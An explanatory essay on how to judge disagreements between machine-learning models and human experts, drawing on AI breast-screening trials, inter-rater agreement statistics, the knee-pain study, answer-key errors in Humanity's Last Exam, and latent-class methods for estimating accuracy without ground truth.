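# When a machine's prediction contradicts human experts: telling an error from a perception humans lack

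## When a model and an expert disagree: the question and the basic arithmetic

Machine-learning models now make many of the judgements that trained people make, such as whether an X-ray shows cancer, whether a molecule is toxic or whether a film review is favourable. When the model and the person disagree, somebody has to decide which to believe, usually before anyone knows the right answer and sometimes when nobody ever will. The problem is older than present-day AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' informal predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas could do better (recounted in Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*). But Meehl's formulas had only a handful of terms, so anyone could read them, which is not true of a modern neural network.

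Some of the best-recorded disagreements come from breast screening. In May 2023 Yvonne Cook, a woman in her sixties from Aberdeen, had a routine mammogram, an X-ray used to find breast cancer before symptoms appear. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the standard reading of hers did not lead to a recall. Mia, a model the local health service was testing, flagged the images. The clinic then called her back, and a scan confirmed a small grade 2 tumour. Cook described it as "too small to be detected by the human eye" in the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*.

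De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that Mia flagged 1,345 of 10,889 mammograms that the ordinary reading had passed. Two or three senior readers then reviewed each flagged mammogram with Mia's markings in front of them. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom, including Cook, had cancer. The other 1,334 flags led to no diagnosis. Someone who knew only that Mia and the human readers had disagreed could not have told Cook's mammogram from the other 1,344.

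### Five readings of a disagreement

The model may be wrong. The senior readers in Aberdeen gave a reason for each flag they dismissed. In 54% of these cases, the woman's earlier mammograms showed that nothing had changed, and in 30% the outlined area had benign features. The readers saw no lesion in only 2.4%. So Mia had mostly outlined something real that the readers had reason to think harmless. It had no access to patients' histories, and the BBC's *NHS AI test spots tiny cancers missed by doctors* reported that it would flag cysts that earlier scans had already shown to be harmless. A dismissal is still an expert's opinion, and follow-up over time gives firmer evidence. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) describes Norwegian mammograms that two models scored as high-risk but that were not followed by cancer within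 six years.

The expert may also have missed something that experts can see. Breast radiologists look at around 5,000 scans a year and up to 100 in a session, and Gerald Lip, who led the Aberdeen trial, told the BBC about fatigue and colleagues chatting in the background. Four of the eleven extra cancers had already gone to arbitration, where a third reader decides because the first two disagree, so one person had probably been suspicious of those four before anyone saw Mia's output. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that 23% of the cancers found at screening in Norway had been caught by only one of the two radiologists. This kind of oversight is easy to correct, because the expert only needs to be shown where to look.

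Pointing to an area does not help if the model uses evidence that no human recognizes, because the radiologist still sees normal tissue there. This may explain the cases in Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, where models marked the site of a cancer years before its diagnosis and radiologists, looking back, still found little or nothing suspicious there. Cook's remark about the human eye suggests the same, but an oversight would explain her case about as well. The senior readers recalled her after looking at what Mia had outlined, and they had been instructed to recall for subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones. They may have seen something faint, or they may have been unsure and relied on Mia's result.

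A model's prediction and an expert's judgement can also both be right when they answer different questions. A radiologist reading a screening mammogram decides whether anything on it warrants a recall. AISmartDensity, a Swedish tool, produces a score from three components: the woman's underlying risk, the chance that her breast tissue is masking a tumour, and visible signs of cancer. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) offered MRI scans to women whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative but whose scores were in the top 6.9%. Of the 559 women who had the scan, 36 (6.4%) had cancer. The radiologists may have read some of those 36 mammograms correctly, since a mammogram does not show every tumour. A clear MRI also does not refute a high score, because part of the score reflects a woman's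 risk in the years ahead.

Finally, a disagreement may have no correct answer. If a model labels a lukewarm film review negative and a reader calls it positive, there may be no true label to find. It can be unclear whether a task is of this kind. Xu and colleagues write that no oracle, meaning a source of true labels, exists for the language tasks they analyse, which include judging the sentiment of a text. Yet they treat the true label as something unobserved that human labels only approximate, and they conclude that some models probably match it more often than the average human annotator does. That conclusion can be correct only if true labels exist. A question with no correct answer is different from one whose answer nobody can observe. Screening sometimes finds cancers that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime, which doctors call overdiagnosis. A particular treated tumour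 either was or was not one of them, but no test can show which.

### How developers train and score a model

Mia is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations governed by a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train such a network, developers collect past images and label each one "cancer" or "no cancer". The network takes in an image's pixel values and produces a number. A training program compares that number with the label and adjusts each weight slightly to bring the two closer together. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. Nobody has to give the network a description of a tumour. The developers then test it on images that were not used in training. RSNA's *Leveraging AI Models to Ease Screening Mammogram Workloads* describes a Norwegian model trained on 600,000 examinations and tested on nearly 130,000 others.

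This procedure depends on the labels. The *ground truth* is the fact a prediction is about (here, whether the woman has cancer), even if nobody can observe it. The *reference label* is the answer people actually score the prediction against. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* shows how the two can differ. In that study, a case counted as cancer only if tissue confirmed it, but a screening result could count as negative simply because both radiologists had judged the images normal. An undetected tumour could therefore be labelled negative.

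A *false positive* is a case that the model flags but whose reference label is negative for the condition. Imaging Technology News (2025) printed an example in which a system circled an asymmetry, the radiologist saw nothing wrong, and no cancer was diagnosed within a year, the study's cut-off. The case would still have counted as a false positive if a tumour had been found in the thirteenth month.

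Two rates describe how well a judge, human or machine, performs. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the judge clears. A model like Mia outputs a number between 0 and 1, and someone chooses the threshold above which that number counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported on a system that would have recalled 14% of women at one threshold and 41.8% at a lower one, when radiologists recalled 7.2%. Some disagreements therefore come from the choice of threshold. De Vries and colleagues calculated that at Mia's next stricter setting, the 1,345 disputed flags in Aberdeen would have fallen to 896, and the system would still have flagged ten of the eleven extra cancers.

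When researchers want a score that does not depend on the threshold, they usually use the *AUROC*, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC still depends on the reference label. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the same model scores gave an AUROC of 0.98 when only cancers found at screening counted as positive, and 0.93 when the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds.

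These measures don't explain why a model flagged a particular image. A radiologist can give a reason, such as a mass with spiky edges or a cluster of calcium specks, and a colleague can check it. Mia recommends a recall and outlines up to three regions in yellow. The outlines show where to look but not what is wrong there. The recommendation is based on a number computed through a vast series of multiplications and additions, using weights that aren't labelled with features like "spiky edge". Any grounds the network has are somewhere in that arithmetic, and finding them takes separate analysis.

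### Who is right in a single disagreement

It is tempting to settle a disagreement by asking which judge is more accurate in general. A small calculation shows how far that goes. Take a model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and an expert with 90% for both. Assume that their errors are independent given the truth: among people with the disease, a miss by the model makes a miss by the expert no more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among the healthy. (Real judges often stumble on the same cases, and such correlated errors would change the figures.)

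In a group where half the people have the disease, the model is right and the expert wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and the expert is right and the model wrong in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. They therefore disagree in 14% of cases, and the model is right in 9.5 ÷ 14, or 68%, of those. This is well below the model's overall accuracy of 95% because the disagreements exclude all the cases that both got right.

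Now let 1% of people have the disease, close to the rate in the Aberdeen cohort. Then 1,000 of every 100,000 people are ill, and the verdicts are as follows.

| Verdicts | With the disease | Without the disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 855 | 495 | 63% |
| Only the model flags | 95 | 4,455 | 2.1% |
| Only the expert flags | 45 | 9,405 | 0.5% |
| Neither flags | 5 | 84,645 | 0.006% |

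Disease is present in about 2% of the cases that only the model flags and about 0.5% of those that only the expert flags. The model is more accurate than the expert on both measures, but about 98% of the cases it alone flags are false alarms.

The model is still right in 9,500 of the 14,000 disagreements, or 68%. But in 9,405 of those 9,500 cases, the expert raised a false alarm and the model correctly cleared the patient. The 68% average is accurate, but it is no guide to judging a mammogram that only the model has flagged.

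The model alone flags 9.5% of people with the disease and 4.5% of people without it, so a flag from the model alone multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.1. If 1 in 100 people have the disease, that raises the chance to about 2 in 100. A flag from the expert alone roughly halves the odds. A flag from the model alone is more likely right than wrong only where more than about 32% of people have the disease. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are ill, such a flag would be right 68% of the time. Judging a single case therefore requires knowing how common the condition is among similar people and which judge flagged the disease, as well as overall accuracy.

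Experts sometimes catch what a model misses. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* reproduces two mammograms from earlier research by Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues. On one, all six radiologists in a test found a cancer that the model missed. On the other, the model found a cancer that all six missed.

A Swedish trial allows a rough comparison with real patients. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, describes how two radiologists and a model independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Recall decisions then followed a group discussion. The model alone flagged 1,886 examinations, and 19 of those women (1.0%) had cancer. A single radiologist alone flagged 1,858, with 9 cancers (0.5%). As in the table, a lone flag from either side is nearly always a false alarm, but the model's is more informative.

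These are minimum figures, because only recalled women had further tests. The discussion group recalled 14.2% of the women whom one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom the model had flagged, so more cancers could have gone undetected in the model's group. The researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* say this gap may be because the radiologists mistrusted the software or because the signs on those images were less obvious to a human reader. In Aberdeen, 1,345 flags yielded 11 cancers, or 0.8%. This is also a minimum, because de Vries and colleagues do not yet have three years of follow-up.

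A flag that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still be worth checking if the check is quick. The senior readers in Aberdeen spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the disputed mammograms. One in five of the 55 women they recalled had cancer, close to the 21.9% among women the same centre recalls in the ordinary way.

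## Agreement with experts is not accuracy

The senior readers in Aberdeen dismissed 1,290 of Mia's 1,345 disputed flags. Until the women have had years of follow-up, the trial can show how often the readers agreed with Mia, but not how often they were right to overrule it. Many machine-learning systems never get such a check, because experts supply the reference labels and no later event corrects them. *Accuracy* is how often a judge matches the ground truth, while *agreement* is how often two judges give the same answer, right or wrong. A score against expert labels measures agreement, though developers usually report it as accuracy.

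### What a score against an expert measures

Take a set of yes-or-no questions that have right answers. The expert is right with probability a and the model with probability m, and their errors are independent. They give the same answer if both are right, which has probability am, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − m). So:

agreement = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

Here is how three models would score against an expert who is right 90% of the time.

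| Model | Accuracy | Score against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its own, independent mistakes | 95% | 86% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the expert, mistakes included | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate model ranks first on agreement with the expert. The perfect model loses ten points because the expert is wrong on a tenth of the questions. No model can agree with this expert on more than 90% of the questions without repeating some of the expert's mistakes.

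Without assuming independence, we can infer much less from a score. Suppose a model agrees with the same 90%-accurate expert on 86% of questions and disagrees on 14%. If the expert is right in every disagreement, the model's accuracy is 90 − 14 = 76%. If the disagreements include all of the expert's mistakes, the model is wrong only on the other 4%, and its accuracy is 96%. The model could therefore be much worse than the expert or clearly better. Even with independent errors, calculating the model's accuracy m from agreement requires knowing the expert's accuracy a. Finding a takes either the ground truth or a comparison of several judges, which the next section covers.

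Hospitals choose AI tools partly by how well their outputs match expert labels. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Each tool had scored highly against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations in practice. The managers looked for the reason and found that the labels themselves were uncertain. A label records an expert's verdict but not the practices experts use to deal with doubt. One hospital's experience can't show how common the problem is, but high scores were a poor guide to all five tools there.

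### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also looks impressive whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Two radiologists who each recalled 5% of women at random would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each kept the same overall share of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) used a version for more than two judges to measure agreement among three language models that sorted grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance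 would have given 65%, so kappa was (0.80 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.43, which is moderate on the usual scale.

A high kappa among experts shows that they agree for some reason other than chance. They may be right, or they may have learned the same mistake from a textbook. The copying model in the table has a kappa of 1 with its expert, while the perfect model would have a kappa of only 0.80 with that expert if half the right answers were yes. Low agreement is more informative, because when two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong.

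### How a model can outdo its teachers

Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, gathered about twenty comparisons of formulas with clinicians on outcomes such as success in training and parole violation. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. But people had fitted those formulas to what actually happened, so the formulas would not necessarily repeat a clinician's errors. The comparisons therefore don't show whether a model trained on experts' labels, including the mistaken ones, can do better than the experts.

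In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula, a weighted sum of the scores, that predicted that clinician's verdicts as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to set the weights. The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians' own verdicts. The gain is small, and the diagnoses also came from clinicians. A person may weigh the same score differently from one patient to the next, but a formula always weighs it the same way, so it keeps the clinician's general policy without the inconsistency.

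With several experts, the effect is larger. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. All three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A neural network can get a similar benefit even if only one expert labels each image. When similar images carry conflicting labels, training pulls the network's output towards the average label, and the random mistakes largely cancel.

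A majority vote does not remove mistakes that the experts share. Suppose all the judges are wrong on the same 10% of cases and independently right on eight-ninths of the others. Each judge is right 80% of the time, but a majority vote of three is right only 87% of the time, and a majority vote of a thousand could never pass 90%. A model trained on their labels would learn the shared mistakes as readily as the correct answers.

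Tests against expert labels also understate the improvement. Two independent judges who are each 80% accurate agree with each other on 68% of cases. A model that reached 89.6% accuracy by averaging would agree with a fourth such judge on about 74%. Its gain of almost ten points in accuracy would appear as a gain of about six points in agreement, and the model would seem to be wrong about a quarter of the time.

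### How much experts disagree, and over what

HealthBench, a test of chatbots' medical answers, provides evidence of how often experts disagree. Physicians read a conversation and a chatbot's reply, then decide whether the reply meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases had two graders, and graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all judgements were "met", chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at a little under 0.4.

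Little of the disagreement came from some physicians being harsher than others. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, while the criterion accounted for 15.8% and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most erratic physicians, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. They were no higher than usual when the medicine was uncertain, perhaps because physicians can agree that a reply handles an open question well. But missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation is still unexplained.

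Psychiatrists in a smaller study disagreed more, and for clearer reasons. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three certified psychiatrists 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. Each psychiatrist rated every answer on eight qualities, using the same instructions. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. On one quality, another measure showed less agreement than expected by chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage.

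Interviews suggested why the three psychiatrists disagreed. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third judged answers in light of the person's culture. Each applied a coherent approach, yet their average ratings differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Averaging such scores may give a number that matches nobody's view of good care. Three raters are too few to show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, but the study shows that training and shared instructions are not enough to produce agreement.

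Disagreement among the experts who label cases limits how well anyone can score against their labels. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) model an expert's expected accuracy on a case as the share of similar experts who choose the majority label. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford that five radiologists had labelled and three others had read separately. The three matched the majority label 95% of the time when the five were unanimous and 63% of the time when the five split three to two, close to the predicted 60%.

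Disagreement among the experts who label the cases can make a weak model look as good as a specialist. On support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, radiologists beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 points where the labellers were unanimous, measured by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. Where the labellers were split, the models came out slightly ahead, because the radiologists' score fell from 0.98 to 0.72 while the models' scores hardly changed. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. This helps to expose a poor model, but it can't identify one that detects something radiologists miss, because the labellers may be unanimous and wrong on those cases.

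Whether disagreement among experts is noise depends on what would resolve it. Two radiologists who differ over a faint shadow are disagreeing about a fact, and a better image or a biopsy might settle it. If each would also answer differently on another day, averaging their answers helps. The psychiatrists could have known every fact about a patient and still disagreed about how directive a reply should be. That question may have no single right answer until someone chooses the aim of the reply.

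Many tasks mix questions of fact with questions of value. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Market size is at least partly a matter of fact, while innovativeness depends more on what a person values. They tried to adapt a language model to each expert. For most of the experts, adding the expert's own written criteria made the model's predictions worse, by 13 percentage points in one case. Lin and colleagues suggest that part of expert judgement is hard to put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalizations. Either way, when a model disagrees with an expert's label, the label may be hard to check because no one can fully justify it.

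### Knee pain: replacing the experts' label

In a 2021 study, a team led by Emma Pierson trained a model on the pain patients reported instead of on expert labels. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, a breakdown of the joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale decades ago on white British patients, and it predicts pain poorly. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The usual explanation was that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress. Pierson's team investigated whether some of it came from problems inside the knee that the grades didn't capture.

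The team trained a network to predict the radiologists' grades. Its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades, so it would have missed much of what the radiologists missed. For the main experiment, they instead trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. The score comes from a questionnaire and runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain). They trained the network on 25,049 observations and tested it on 11,320 from 1,295 other patients.

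In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers used regression to estimate how large the gap would be between patients with equally severe knee damage. When they measured severity by the radiologists' grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the original gap. When they measured it by the model's prediction, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43%, 4.7 times as much as the grade. The model also accounted for more of the pain gap between income groups (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and between education groups (30%, compared with 8%).

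Several checks suggest that the model was not just reproducing the grades or inferring a patient's race. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists record explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions. The predictions still tracked pain after the researchers controlled for race, income and education. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those for whom the model predicted worse pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits. When the team trained the model on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, it outperformed the grade every time. When the training set included no Black patients, the model accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size.

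The philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that the study assumes, without giving a causal explanation, that the cause of the gap lies inside the knee. The groups might differ, for instance, in how physically demanding their work is. Nobody knows which features of the X-ray the network uses, so a doctor cannot check them. Grote and Keeling also discuss the possibility that the model is less accurate for white patients, though they call this speculative.

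The model was also a weak predictor of pain in individuals. It explained 16% of the variation, compared with 10% for the grade. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained separate models on the same archive of X-rays and explained 14%. Their pain classifier caught 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. At the nearest threshold for which they give full counts, it flagged 62% of all painful knees and 39% of the rest. A classifier that flags this many knees will catch many painful ones of any grade, so the 56% is weak evidence that it detects something the scale doesn't measure. Among knees with the worst grade but little pain, it correctly classified only 13 of 88.

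The result about the racial gap is stronger than the predictions for individuals. If surgeons used the model's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The study could not test whether those patients would benefit, and it does not show that the radiologists misread the X-rays. A radiologist can correctly give a painful knee a grade of 0, because the scale measures certain visible changes, not pain. The experts agreed on a measure that left out part of what mattered to the patient, and more agreement among them would not have revealed the omission.

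### Wrong answers in an expert-written exam

Experts can also be wrong about questions that have definite answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025 to test the best language models. According to the research group Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. The organizers discarded questions that the models of the time answered correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

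That filter was more likely to keep a question if its official answer was wrong. It marked a model correct only when the model matched the question writer's answer, so if the writer was wrong and the model right, the model was marked wrong and the question stayed in. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 and keeps 190. If no model happens to match a wrong answer, the filter also keeps all 50 faulty questions, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240). Human review was unlikely to catch them all. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

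In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The benchmark's makers also checked a health-focused subset, and the error rate they estimated depended on how they handled disagreement among experts. It was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer.

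A team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They passed 668 unchanged and corrected 1,143, though some corrections changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer. One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that computer chips introduce small rounding differences. But the acceptance rule compares the two models' probabilities, which are equal when the models are identical, so the right answer is exactly 100%.

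After the team corrected such errors, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only set. Part of the gain may come from clearer wording. The models also tended to be confident in answers that the original key marked wrong, which suggests that confident disagreement can help locate errors in the key.

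When questions have many possible answers, two independent wrong answers rarely match, so the rate of agreement is roughly the model's accuracy multiplied by the answer key's accuracy. A perfect model therefore scores only about 80% against a key that is 80% correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. On those 99, a perfect model would have scored about 84%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have learned some of the key's mistakes.

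Corrected answer keys also need some caution. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and used strong disagreement with the key as one sign of a possible error. Experts made the final decisions, but this method is better at finding errors the models don't share than errors they do. For 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam, the team could not establish whether the question and its answer were sound.

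## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Even when nobody can check the answers, we can estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree with one another. This usually requires at least three judges and the strong assumption that they make mistakes independently. The arithmetic is exact, but the assumption often fails. If a group of experts shares mistakes, the method can rank a more accurate model below them.

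### Three judges and no answer key

Take a long list of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer yes. Three judges answer them independently, and each is as accurate on the yeses as on the noes. Write p for a judge's accuracy and e = 2p − 1 for the judge's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for someone who is always right. The formula for agreement between two independent judges then becomes:

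agreement = (1 + e₁e₂) ÷ 2

Doubling the observed agreement and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product of two judges' edges. This product alone doesn't determine each judge's accuracy. If they agree on 74% of questions, the product is 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%. A third judge adds two more products, giving three equations for three unknowns.

| Judges | Agreement | Product of edges |
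|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that involve judge 1 and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Then e₂ = 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6 and e₃ = 0.32 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4, so judge 2 is right 80% of the time and judge 3 is right 70% of the time. Judges with these accuracies produce exactly the agreements used here.

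Judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same table, so the method also has to assume that the judges do better than chance. It needs many questions too. With only 100, luck could easily move the agreement between judges 2 and 3 from 62% to 58%, which would raise the estimate for judge 1 from 90% to 99%.

### The general method

Most judges are better at one kind of answer than the other. A radiologist may miss a quarter of the cases of some condition and still raise very few false alarms. So each judge has two unknown rates, sensitivity and specificity, and the condition's prevalence (how common it is) is also unknown. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the amount of data. Three judges can return eight combinations of yes and no. Because the shares of those combinations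 must add up to 1, they supply seven independent numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns. Two judges supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

Hui and Walter found a way to manage with two judges in 1980, by having them examine two populations. That gives six numbers for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both, and the tests must err independently once the animal's true state is fixed. If p is now the prevalence, the chance that both tests come back positive is:

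sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × p + (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂) × (1 − p)

Similar expressions cover the other three combinations. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because the true class of each case is hidden. The condition that sensitivity is constant can fail in breast screening. Walter and Irwig point out that breast tissue changes with age, so a mammogram's error rates may differ between younger and older women.

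Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, handled any number of judges and possible answers. Their model gives each judge a table of error rates showing how often the judge gives each answer for each true answer. A computer estimates these rates.

1. Take a provisional answer to each question, for instance the majority vote.
2. Compare each judge with the provisional answers to estimate the judge's error rates, and count how common each answer is.
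3. For each question, work out how probable each answer is. Start from how common the answer is, then multiply by the chance that each judge would have responded as they did if it were true.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Independence enters in step 3, because multiplying the judges' chances together treats each verdict as separate evidence.

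Walter and Irwig applied the same kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had looked for pleural thickening, scarring of the lung's lining. All three saw it in 34 men, and at least one saw it in 179.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases missed, by the model's estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Cases missed, scored against the majority | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
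| False alarms, by the model's estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Judging the readers against the majority vote makes all three look more accurate, because the majority misses cases too. The model also estimates that 5.4% of the men had pleural thickening, compared with 4.5% by majority vote. With these estimates, step 3 gives a man flagged only by reader 1 a 27% chance of having it, and a man flagged only by reader 2 a 6% chance. A majority vote would have cleared both men. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points on the readers' miss rates.

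In Dawid and Skene's own, much smaller example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated every patient three times. That leaves 63 unknowns to estimate from 315 ratings. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the original algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did on these data, and that such rates are rarely believable. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak prior assumption that each rater is right about 60% of the time.

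Researchers now use Dawid and Skene's method to evaluate AI systems. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues use it to estimate each annotator's error rates, but they keep the probabilities from step 3 instead of settling on one answer, so an AI response that is probably correct earns most of the credit. They wanted rankings of AI systems that would not change much with the choice of annotators. They tested this on MT-Bench, where 65 people had judged answers from six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6% of them. When the researchers dropped annotators at random, the spread in a chatbot's rank averaged 0.20 places, compared with 0.26 for majority-vote rankings.

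The gain depends on the data. When annotators mostly agreed, every method gave the same ranking, and on a small medical set with two annotators the new method was slightly less stable than a majority vote. In simulations, Dawid and Skene's version recovered the systems' true scores best. A stable ranking can also be wrong, because if all the annotators prefer the same kind of bad answer, dropping some of them doesn't change the ranking. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes annotators err independently, and that shared biases or training could break this assumption.

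### What happens when experts share mistakes

Suppose two experts and a model answer the balanced yes-or-no questions. Each expert is right 80% of the time, and the two share every mistake. The model is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. The experts agree with each other on every question, so the estimated product of their edges is 1. The model agrees with each expert on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of questions, so the estimated product of its edge and each expert's is 0.48. For each expert, e² = 1 × 0.48 ÷ 0.48 = 1, so e = 1. For the model, e² = 0.48 × 0.48 ÷ 1, so e = 0.48.

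The method therefore estimates that the two experts are right 100% of the time and the model 74%, even though the model is the most accurate of the three. Adding more questions would not correct this, because two perfect experts and a model that really was 74% accurate would produce the same pattern of verdicts.

This can happen even when the experts share only some of their mistakes. If they agree on 74% of questions, instead of the 68% expected from independent errors, the method gives an accuracy of about 85% for both the experts and the model, and the model's ten-point lead disappears from the estimates. That much agreement requires a correlation of only 0.19 between the experts' errors, where 0 means that one expert's mistake makes the other's no more likely and 1 means that they always err together. At a correlation of 0.39, the method gives 89% for the experts and 81% for the model.

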